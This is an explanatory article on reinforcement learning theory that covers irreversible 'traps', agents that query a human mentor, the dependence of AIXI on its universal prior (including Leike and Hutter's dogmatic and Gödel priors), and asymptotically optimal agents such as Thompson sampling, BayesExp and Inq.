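# Agents that ask a human mentor before taking possibly irreversible actions

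## Why trial and error fails when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that asks for help is a learning program that can let a human or another trusted controller choose its next action. The helper is called the mentor (some papers say "advisor" or "teacher"), and a step on which the agent asks is called a query. Computer scientists study such agents because programs ordinarily learn how to act by trying actions and observing the results, which is a terrible way to learn about some actions. For example, a surgical robot that learned this way could kill patients while finding out which cuts are fatal.

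### Agents, rewards and regret

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Most of the theory describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the present state and action. The agent has to collect as much reward as it can without knowing those probabilities at the start.

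One way to keep total reward finite is to add it up over a fixed horizon of T steps. Another is discounting, which multiplies reward that arrives n steps from now by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. With discounting, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) therefore plays roughly the same role as T.

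Because the agent starts out ignorant, it must sometimes explore, which means taking actions that do not look best in order to learn about them. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes a standard method called ε-greedy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated long-run reward. A Bayesian agent learns differently. It keeps a list of world-models, which are hypotheses about what the environment returns after each action, and gives each one a probability. These probabilities are its prior before it has seen anything, and its posterior once it has revised them using its observations.

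Regret is the expected reward of a reference policy minus the expected reward of the agent. The reference is usually the best possible policy for the environment, though some work on mentors uses the mentor's policy. Every learner has some regret, so theorists ask how fast it grows. If it grows more slowly than the number of steps, it is sublinear, and the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For instance, if regret after T steps is the square root of T, it is 10 after 100 steps (0.1 per step) and 1,000 after a million steps (0.001 per step). An algorithm with guaranteed sublinear regret can reasonably be said to learn its environment.

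Such algorithms exist for the simplest case, the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts and there are no states to move between. They work because a bad pull wastes only that pull and doesn't make later ones any worse.

### One wrong first move

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a very small example in which trial and error fails. The agent starts in state s₁. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in s₁. Action b moves it to state s₂, where it stays and receives 0 on every step, whatever it does. A second world is identical except that a and b are swapped. The agent does not know which world it is in.

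The agent has seen nothing before its first step, so it must choose a with the same probability p in both worlds, and b with probability 1 − p. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 steps, so that the best policy earns 1,000 in either world. In the first world, the agent loses all of that if it opens with b, so its regret is at least (1 − p) × 1,000. In the second, it loses all of that if it opens with a, so its regret is at least p × 1,000. These two figures add up to 1,000, so at least one of them must be 500 or more. A learner that always opens with a has no regret in the first world and 1,000 in the second. With p = 0.9, the regrets are at least 100 and 900. Tossing a coin and then repeating whatever worked gives 500 in each world, and no learner can improve on that in the worse of its two worlds. This minimum is proportional to the horizon, so over a million steps it is 500,000. Later learning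 cannot reduce it, because the loss depends on a choice the agent makes before its first observation.

Here the agent learns exactly which world it is in after only one step, but by then it is too late to use the information.

Kosoy calls s₂ a trap, meaning a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the agent reaches it. By contrast, if a mistake takes 50 steps to put right, the agent loses about 50 steps of reward whether the horizon is a thousand steps or a billion, so the effect on its average reward shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer.

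Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the same problem with "Heaven or Hell": one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. They stress that caution alone does not solve the problem, because the action the agent refuses to try may be the one that leads to high reward. This remains true if the agent has a third action, c, which is harmless in both possible worlds and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that always takes c loses 500 of the possible 1,000 in each world. An agent that takes c for 200 steps and then gambles loses 100 in each world while it waits, and at least 800 more across the two worlds from the gamble. Its total loss is also at least 1,000, so it loses at least 500 in one of the worlds.

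Standard exploration is worse than a single gamble because it repeats the risk at every step. In the first world, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 acts at random on one step in ten, even if it already correctly rates a as the better action. Half of those random actions are b, so the agent falls into the trap with probability 0.05 on each step. Its chance of still being in s₁ after 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6 per cent. Kosoy observes that, for this reason, algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to the exploration methods, most of which they describe as "blind to the risk of actions".

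### What theorists assume instead

No algorithm can solve the two-world problem as it stands, so anyone proving a theorem about learning in MDPs has to rule it out. Plaut and colleagues sort the existing work by whether it assumes all errors are recoverable, gives the agent prior knowledge, or provides outside help.

Recoverability is by far the most common assumption, and it takes several forms. Sometimes it is a condition on the transitions. An MDP is called communicating if, from any state, some policy eventually leads to any other. Writers on safety often call this "ergodic", although strictly that term means the stronger condition that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. The state s₂ violates both conditions because nothing leads out of it. In another form of the assumption, the designer divides time into episodes and resets the agent to the start after each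 one. If the agent is reset every ten steps, the two-world problem becomes easy, because the agent can try a first, lose at most ten, and never need to make a mistake again, however long it runs.

The definition of regret can also build in the assumption. Suppose that regret compares the agent at every step with a reference policy that starts from the agent's current state. In s₂ every action gives a reward of 0, so the best policy there also earns 0, and an agent in Hell incurs no regret from its second step onwards. Kosoy notes that some analyses of episodic learning measure regret this way. So does standard online learning, the branch of theory in which an agent must perform well while it learns. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this theory always compares the agent with the best policy on the same sequence of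 inputs, so the agent is never penalized for having caused worse inputs. Asymptotic optimality is similar, because it requires only that an agent eventually act as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up.

Trial and error is reasonable in a board game, where losing does little harm and the next game starts from the same position. In an operating theatre, even the first fatal experiment is unacceptable, and a robotic vehicle, as Plaut and colleagues put it, cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. A company can replace a wrecked car and begin another trip, but treating this as a reset counts the crash as at most one episode's lost reward and lets the learner crash as often as it needs to. Sublinear regret also allows repeated disasters. If each unit of regret is a dead patient, a guarantee that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of operations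 permits a thousand deaths in a million operations.

Simulators can be reset after a mistake, so the objection to trial and error mostly doesn't apply where a simulator is faithful. Kosoy limits the objection to tasks such as surgery, rescue or the control of a spaceship, for which no simulation captures all the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that any sufficiently general agent will meet situations absent from its laboratory training, and that trained models often behave unpredictably in such situations.

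A smaller body of work allows for catastrophe and gives the agent information beforehand about how to avoid it. Much of this work uses constrained MDPs, in which the agent must maximise reward while satisfying safety constraints. Some papers give the agent the exact constraint, so it knows from the start which actions are catastrophic. Others let the agent learn the constraint as it acts, but they give it a policy that is already safe by some margin, reset it periodically, and let it observe the safety cost of its actions.

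Prior knowledge can also take the form of examples. García and Fernández describe how two researchers won the helicopter-control task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition by evolving a population of neural networks. The researchers seeded the population with networks that cloned error-free teachers and allowed only slight changes to them. Crashes carried a large negative reward, so the highest score implied few crashes. García and Fernández note that the approach has a weakness once the agent explores beyond its initial training, because it may reach states its teachers never covered. This gap is serious for driving, since demonstrations by good drivers seldom include the moments just before an accident. In surgery, a full safety constraint would require listing every way to harm a patient before the first operation.

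A Bayesian prior is also a form of prior knowledge, and in the two-world problem it helps only to the extent that it is accurate. An agent that gives the first world a probability of 90 per cent will take action a first. Its expected loss is 100 out of 1,000, but if the second world is the real one, it loses all 1,000.

Kosoy argues that prior knowledge is not much to ask for, because people who can perform a task already know what is dangerous in it. The difficulty is getting that knowledge into the machine, since much of it is complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. A mentor can help because they don't have to write anything down and only have to say what to do in the situation at hand. But somebody competent, such as a surgeon standing by or a backup driver behind the wheel, must be available for as long as the agent may need to ask, and must answer in time. There is often time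 to pause for an answer during an operation, but there may not be in a car at motorway speed.

### Asking for help

In the two-world problem, one query is enough if the mentor knows the environment. The agent asks on its first step, and the mentor takes action a. If the agent knows that its mentor avoids traps, it can take a on every later step and have no regret.

Najar and Chetouani trace the idea that a program might learn by being told back to the "Advice Taker" that John McCarthy described in 1959. In 1992 Jeffery Clouse and Paul Utgoff added an interface to a reinforcement learner that let a human teacher watch it and supply an action whenever the teacher saw fit, but this required somebody to watch all the time. *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), a doctoral dissertation that Kosoy and others date to 1997, instead made the learner responsible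 for asking.

García and Fernández describe the "ask for help" protocol, in which the learner measures its own confidence at each step and asks the mentor for help when confidence is low. The mentor answers with the action it would take in the learner's place. The learner carries out that action as if it had chosen it, collects the reward, and updates its estimates with whatever reinforcement learning algorithm it runs. Clouse used two rules for when to ask. Under uniform asking, the learner spreads its requests evenly, and a parameter sets the percentage of steps on which it asks. Under uncertainty-based asking, the learner looks at its Q-values, its estimates of the long-run reward from each available action. It asks when the highest and lowest are close together, since this suggests that it has no firm view.

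García and Fernández report that this second rule gives odd results in mazes. An agent in a maze can usually undo a wrong step, so the true values of its actions hardly differ. Suppose reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, the exit is 20 steps away, and γ is 0.99. The right step is worth about 0.82. A step the wrong way makes the journey two steps longer and is worth about 0.80. Because these values are so close, even a learner that knew the maze perfectly could keep asking forever.

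The opposite failure matters more for safety. A wide gap between Q-values shows that the learner prefers one action, but it can prefer an action it has never tried. Designers often set the starting estimates high to encourage exploration. In Kosoy's first world, a learner with inflated estimates would begin by asking, repeatedly see a yield a reward of 1, and lower its estimate of a, while its estimate of the untried b stayed high. Once the gap passed the threshold, the learner would count as confident, stop asking, and take b.

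Clouse did not offer a guarantee against traps. Da Silva, Glatt and Costa report in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that Clouse used an automated mentor of moderate skill and concluded that too much advice may hamper the learner. More than twenty years later, Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for an agent that avoids traps by using prior knowledge or human intervention.

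García and Fernández tied asking more directly to danger in their PI-SRL algorithm. The agent remembers situations it has been in and what it did there, and asks the mentor whenever the nearest remembered situation is farther away than some threshold. The researchers came to think the sharp threshold was a mistake, because by the time a situation is that far from anything familiar, advice may come too late. A later version follows the mentor with a probability that rises smoothly with distance.

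The designs that do come with proofs are meant to meet two demands together, which Plaut and colleagues state most plainly. The agent's performance should approach the mentor's, so that regret measured against the mentor is sublinear in T. The agent should also become self-sufficient, so that the number of queries is sublinear in T too. Either demand is trivial to meet alone, because an agent can match the mentor by asking at every step or avoid queries by never asking.

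Limiting queries saves the mentor's effort and may also prevent the mentor's advice from getting worse. *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva et al.), a survey of learners that take instruction from people or other programs, notes that human attention is limited, that frequent requests become tedious, and that people who tire of watching a learner may instruct it badly. A sublinear limit can still allow many queries. Over T = 1,000,000 steps, a query count equal to the square root of T is 1,000, but T to the power 0.9 is also sublinear and gives about 250,000.

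The first demand only requires the agent to do as well as its mentor, so an agent that matches a mediocre surgeon meets it. Kosoy instead measures regret against the best possible policy, but has to assume that the mentor never steps into a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action.

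## Bayes-optimal agents that a bad prior keeps from exploring

In the two-world problem, a prior helps only if it favours the right world. The choice of prior also matters for AIXI, an agent whose prior rules nothing out and favours simple explanations, and which weighs the risk of each experiment against what it might gain. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but later results undermine that claim. They show that AIXI's behaviour can depend almost entirely on the choice of computer used to measure simplicity, which looks like a technicality.

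### How AIXI chooses an action

On each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its history is all the actions and percepts so far. An environment is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next percept from the history and the latest action. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can describe, not only MDPs. These environments include slot machines, board games, MDPs with traps, and worlds whose rules change on the thousandth step.

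The prior over these environments comes from program length. Hutter fixes a universal Turing machine, which is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and which here plays the part of a programming language. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor. Averaging the predictions of all environments by weight gives the universal mixture, written ξ:

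ξ(percepts given actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts given actions)

The sum runs over all environments ν in the class, and w(ν) is the weight of ν. After each percept, the agent multiplies each weight w(ν) by the probability that ν assigned to that percept, then rescales the weights. If ν assigned the percept zero probability, its weight drops to zero.

To choose an action, AIXI works backwards from the end of its planning horizon. For every history that might have occurred by the last step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward under ξ. It then moves one step earlier and values each action by averaging over the possible percepts, assuming it will choose the best action afterwards. It repeats this until it reaches the present, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It tries an uncertain action when the information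 would improve its later choices enough to make up for any reward it gives up by trying it.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every individual environment. If AIXI considered only the two worlds of the previous section, and the first had a program two bits shorter, the first world would start with four times the weight of the second, and AIXI would take action a. On a different universal machine, the second world might have the shorter program, and AIXI would take b.

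Hutter wrote that AIXI "(slightly)" depends on the choice of machine, which is a fair description for pure prediction. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through a fixed compiler, so if the compiler is 100 bits long, no shortest program grows by more than 100 bits. When the mixture predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant times the length of the sequence's shortest program. Changing the machine therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), specialists in this branch of mathematics have usually treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant for this kind of reason.

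But a predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whatever it guessed. An agent sees only what follows the action it took.

### Learning only from the actions taken

Suppose a slot machine has two levers, and the left one pays 0.5 every time. In one environment, the right lever pays 1 on every pull. In another, the first pull of the right lever breaks the machine, which then pays 0 forever. As long as the agent pulls only the left lever, it receives the same percepts in both environments, so the ratio of their weights stays what it was in the prior. The agent learns to predict the left lever perfectly without learning which of the two environments it is in.

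AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, stress that this generally doesn't extend to actions AIXI never takes. If the prior wrongly makes those actions look bad enough, AIXI will never take them, so it will never get the evidence that would correct the prior.

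Leike and Hutter asked how badly AIXI could behave under an unlucky or malicious choice of machine. They scale values between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.5 means a discounted average reward of 0.5 per step.

The indifference prior is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The prior uses a new universal machine whose programs begin with m extra bits, one for each step. The machine flips the agent's action on every step whose extra bit is 1, then runs the rest of the program on the old machine with the altered actions. Each program that rewards action 0 on some step now has an equally long counterpart that rewards action 1. The mixture averages over both, so it predicts the same percepts whatever the agent does. Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

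This machine is contrived. It has no program of m bits or fewer, and extending the agent's lifetime requires building a new machine.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior is more worrying because it gives the agent a firm preference for a policy that may be terrible, and it works for unlimited lifetimes too. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π. They then define an environment ν in which the agent's fate depends on whether it conforms to π:

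- As long as every action is the one π would have chosen, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ.
- From the first action that differs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 on every step, forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.

A program can describe ν, because π is computable and the mixture ξ itself belongs to the class of environments. (The technical definition of the class only requires a program to approximate the probabilities from below, and this is what lets ξ in.) A universal prior may therefore give ν a large weight, provided that every other environment keeps a weight above zero. Leike and Hutter choose a small positive number ε and define a new mixture:

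ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.05 for ξ. The definition lets the weights sum to less than 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.909, for ν and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.091, for ξ. The agent therefore starts out about 91 per cent sure that any departure from π leads to hell.

As long as the agent follows π, ν copies ξ, so both give every percept the same probability. Each update therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, and after rescaling they are still 0.909 and 0.091, however many steps the agent has taken. A single departure from π would settle whether ν is correct. If any percept other than the one ν predicts followed, ν's weight would fall to zero at once.

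The agent has to decide whether that experiment is worth making. Let V be the value that ξ gives to continuing with π after the history so far. Since ν agrees with ξ about this policy, the value of continuing is also V under the new mixture. If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of departing is at most

0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091.

Whenever V is above 0.1, the agent strictly prefers to conform. The same argument works for every ε, because ε/(1 + ε) is less than ε. It holds even if a departure would certainly bring the maximum reward forever according to ξ.

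Suppose a slot machine's left lever pays 0.15 and its right lever pays 1, and π always pulls the left one. If V stays above 0.1 while the agent learns what the left lever pays, the agent will pull left forever and forgo 0.85 on every step. It deviates from π only if it comes to expect almost no reward from following it, and a smaller ε lowers that threshold further. Leike and Hutter give the example of predicting a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that gets every third bit right earns a third of the available reward, which is less than guessing by coin toss would earn. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI does no better than this policy.

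They also prove a more general result. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, and any margin, however small, some universal prior keeps AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment.

Like AIXI, any Bayesian agent that considers environments with traps can be kept from exploring if someone can reweight its prior arbitrarily. Leike and Hutter note, however, that agents eventually act optimally if all their hypotheses are ergodic MDPs and their planning horizon grows without limit. Ergodicity is the recoverability assumption again. It rules out environments that contain a hell, so the prior can't assign weight to any.

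Fear of untried actions is sometimes rational. In the first of the two worlds, an agent dogmatic about always taking action a would never enter the trap. If π were a competent surgeon's policy, an agent dogmatic about π would operate as safely as the surgeon while it followed π, but it would never find a better technique. The prior is bad because π is arbitrary and nothing the agent has observed supports the threat. A later design, the pessimistic agent, combines deliberate caution with a mentor.

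### The Gödel prior

Hutter also designed AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that limits computing time and program length so that a computer could run it in principle. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will obtain. On each step it runs these programs and takes the action output by the one with the highest estimate.

The Gödel prior leaves this agent with no programs. It uses a universal machine that, on step k, spends k steps of computation searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, before doing its ordinary work. If the machine found one, every program would report a value of 2, although no true value can exceed 1. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the altered machine always gives the same output as the original.

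However, a proof that some program never overstates its value would now also prove that the search never succeeds, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. If AIXI*tl* looks for its proofs in that system, no program passes, whatever the limits on time and length. This failure has nothing to do with exploration, but it shows that a small change of machine can do harm even when the two machines never differ in their output.

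### Stopping for good reason

A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring under a prior that wasn't designed to discourage exploration, and it may be right to stop. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

The agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards. The prior probability that it gives 0 forever is 1/2, and the prior probability of each possible i is 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)). That is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2, and so on, which adds up to the other 1/2. The discount factor is 0.9, so the present step has a tenth of the total weight and all later steps together have the rest.

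An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. Consider instead an agent that tries it once, on step 0, and keeps taking it only if it pays. With probability 1/4 it pays at once and the value is 1. With probability 3/4 the agent gets nothing on that step and 0.5 on every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.

This beats 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on.

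Now suppose the agent tries action 1 on step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The probability of "never" rises to 102/103, leaving only 1/103 for all later starting steps together. Another trial costs the agent a tenth of its remaining value if action 1 still doesn't pay. Even if one generously assumes that the trial would succeed in every case except "never", its value is at most

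(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

Since action 0 is worth 0.5, the agent should not try action 1 again. It won't change its mind later, because taking action 0 gives it no new information about action 1. Exploration can also end for good well before step 100. After a failure on step 9, the same arithmetic gives about 0.496, which is already below 0.5.

The agent may still be wrong. If action 1 starts to give reward on step 500, an agent that gave up after step 100 misses half the available reward on every step from then on. But the prior probability that the rewards start after step 100 is only 1/204, about 0.5%. A single trial sacrifices little reward here, and an agent that had to risk its own destruction to run one would have more reason to stop. Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable to stop exploring in dangerous environments.

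Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that something similar happens to AIXI for every choice of universal machine, and that AIXI is therefore not asymptotically optimal. His argument uses a deterministic environment with a safe action that pays 0.5 and an exploratory action that leads into a long stretch without reward. The stretch gets longer the later the agent explores, so exploring always loses nearly all the future reward the agent still cares about.

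AIXI eventually stops exploring in this environment. If it explored forever, the true value of its policy would be close to 0 each time it started exploring, and since AIXI learns the value of its own policy, its estimate would have to approach 0 as well. But its observations never contradict this environment, so the environment's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w. The safe action is worth 0.5 there, so AIXI's estimate of the best available value can never fall below w/2, which is a contradiction. Now consider a second environment that is identical until AIXI has explored for the last time, but in which the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 on every step afterwards. AIXI has the same history in both environments and therefore acts the same way, so in the second it receives 0.5 forever when it could have had 1.

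Hutter had anticipated part of the difficulty. His 2003 paper includes the two-world problem under the name "HeavenHell", and he accepted that no agent could do well in both worlds. He therefore proposed counting a fatal first move as one wrong decision rather than a lifetime of lost reward, arguing that we shouldn't blame an agent too much for a choice it lacked the information to make. He claimed that AIXI would learn every problem "of relevance" by this standard, though he allowed that strange exceptions might exist. Orseau's second environment is an exception, because AIXI makes a wrong decision there on every step after it stops exploring. A designer can restore asymptotic optimality by adding exploration that the Bayesian calculation doesn't recommend, but the added exploration has its own dangers.

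### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter's other grounds for calling AIXI optimal included Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal.

Even an agent that ignores everything it observes is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer AIXI. If some policy B dominated this agent's policy A, the two would have to choose different actions after some history. But a program can describe an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. This environment therefore belongs to the class, and A does better in it than B, so no policy dominates A.

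Another ground was Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter. It averages the value a policy achieves across all environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score by construction, as long as the measure and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, the score can be almost anything, and an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score any policy can get.

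Leike and Hutter also show how to choose the measure so that a given AIXI scores badly. They give a weight of, say, 0.99 to an environment where the action AIXI takes first leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For any chosen margin, there is also a machine on which a policy of doing nothing scores within that margin of the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine.

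*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the measure. It supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights.

### Natural and unnatural machines

Leike and Hutter prove that bad priors exist, but they don't show that an ordinary choice of machine would produce one. Their priors depend on machines that amount to programming languages in which the shortest programs describe worlds that punish any departure from one arbitrary policy. They say themselves that such machines should count as unnatural. On this evidence alone, I would not expect a designer to choose a dogmatic prior by accident.

 

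"Natural" is hard to define. One proposal requires short compilers between the chosen machine and some reference machine, in both directions. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long lifetime, because running the old machine's programs on the new machine takes m extra bits, or 1,000 bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps. It is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, the old machine's programs need only 4 extra bits on the dogmatic machine. In the other direction, the compiler is roughly as long as a description of the old machine, π and ε, which is short if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing. For the Gödel prior, the old machine's programs need no extra bits. Leike and Hutter point out that the proposal also leaves open which reference machine to use.

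In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid the need for a reference machine. He used compiler lengths to define the probability that one universal machine simulates another, then looked for a stationary distribution, a set of weights on machines that this simulation process would leave unchanged. Such weights would have identified some machines as more natural than others, but no stationary distribution exists.

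Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as "nearly parameter-free", but acknowledges that objective optimality guarantees are hard to prove for universal agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter, extend AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. They accept that bad universal priors, including the dogmatic one, disprove the conjecture that AIXI is asymptotically optimal, and they name added exploration as the remedy. Their own theory fixes a reference machine by convention.

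*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces a different universal agent, AIQI, and proves that it eventually comes within a small margin of optimal performance if its hypotheses include the truth. The result is about AIQI, so Orseau's proof about AIXI still holds.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer to the question of which universal machine to choose. If some class of universal machines is especially suitable for prediction, the machines in that class cannot be free to assign arbitrary weights to other machines or mixtures. A definition of "natural" would have to meet this condition, but many definitions might meet it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) still asks of appeals to simplicity, "low complexity relative to what, and why".

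*Realism about the external world* suggests avoiding the choice of a universal machine by counting as a theory's predictions only those that hold for every such machine. This works well for a theory of prediction, where changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. It would leave AIXI with very few predictions, because a suitable machine can make AIXI imitate any computable policy as closely as one likes.

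## Asymptotically optimal agents that explore until they are destroyed or disabled

AIXI can miss a better action forever because it eventually stops exploring. Other agents never stop, and theorists have proved that they eventually act optimally in every computable environment, provided their priors rule out none of those environments. But because these agents keep exploring, they also keep trying dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent with the strongest guarantee of this kind will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so.

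### Optimal from wherever the agent stands

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of asymptotic optimality. Both compare the agent's value (its discounted average reward from the present step onwards) with the best value that any policy could achieve from the same history. In every environment under consideration, the gap between these values must shrink to zero for an agent to be strongly asymptotically optimal, while the average gap over all steps so far must shrink to zero for it to be weakly asymptotically optimal. Where chance plays a part, the gap or average gap must shrink to zero with probability 1.

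*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between the weak and strong standards with a two-lever example. One lever always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Bad pulls become so rare, with 20 in the first million steps, that the agent's average gap goes to zero and it meets the weak standard for this environment. But if the discount factor is 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at every bad pull, however late it comes, so the agent fails the strong standard.

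Both versions measure the gap from the agent's current history. Every policy does equally badly in a trap, so an agent caught in one counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged that this holds even for an agent that seeks out a "hell" it cannot leave, and they thought the problem was unavoidable for learning in environments with irreversible mistakes.

This makes the standard look easy to meet, and it is much weaker than sublinear regret. But the agent must meet it in every computable environment, including those without traps, which forces it to explore forever. Lattimore and Hutter showed why by extending Orseau's argument about AIXI, using two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking down several times in a row, because each run of zeros opens a gap. Suppose it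 never takes down three times in a row after step 1,000. The second environment is the same until then, but afterwards three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further down. With a discount factor of 0.9, going for this reward is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, while taking up is worth 0.5. A deterministic agent has the same history in both environments, so it never finds the reward, and its gap in the second stays above 0.2.

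No deterministic agent can therefore be strongly optimal in every computable environment. The argument does not rule out an agent that acts partly at random and explores less and less often but never stops. An agent that explores on step t with probability 1/t, for example, explores on average about 14 times in the first million steps and about 21 times in the first billion, and the total has no upper limit.

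Some rewards appear only after a long sequence of the right actions, so isolated random actions are not enough. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that the agent must keep exploring for a whole effective horizon at a time. The effective horizon is the number of steps that account for nearly all the weight in the agent's discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps account for 99 per cent of that weight.

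### Three agents that never stop exploring

Thompson sampling began in 1933 as a method for choosing among slot machines. In the version that Leike and colleagues analysed, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If the environment was too optimistic, the rewards are lower than expected and its posterior weight falls. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps returning to the policy that is best there and gradually learns what that policy yields.

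Leike and colleagues proved that the Thompson sampling agent's expected gap goes to zero, but that the agent is not strongly optimal. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, while a detour of two actions gives no reward but might, after some unknown step, start leading to a lasting reward of 1. However often the detour has failed, it may have opened since, so the agent eventually draws an environment where it is open and tries again. The agent is then committed to finishing the detour, even though turning back halfway would be better if the detour is still closed. With a discount factor of 0.9, this mistake loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and the agent makes it infinitely often. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues list it as such.

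Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines AIXI with an agent that seeks only information. It measures information by how far it expects an experiment to shift its posterior. An experiment that would settle which of two hypotheses is true is worth 1 bit if the agent considers them equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits if it is already 99 per cent sure of one. When the expected information from the most informative policy exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows that policy for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step that maximises expected reward. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent eventually pursues even small amounts of information, but it explores less and less often because its initial uncertainty is limited. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal as long as its effective horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps.

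*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which was the first agent shown to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments that involve chance. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each the most informative plan for the next m steps. At each step, it takes a particular expedition's action with probability proportional to the information it expects from that expedition, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). The limit is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/1,100 for a ten-step one.

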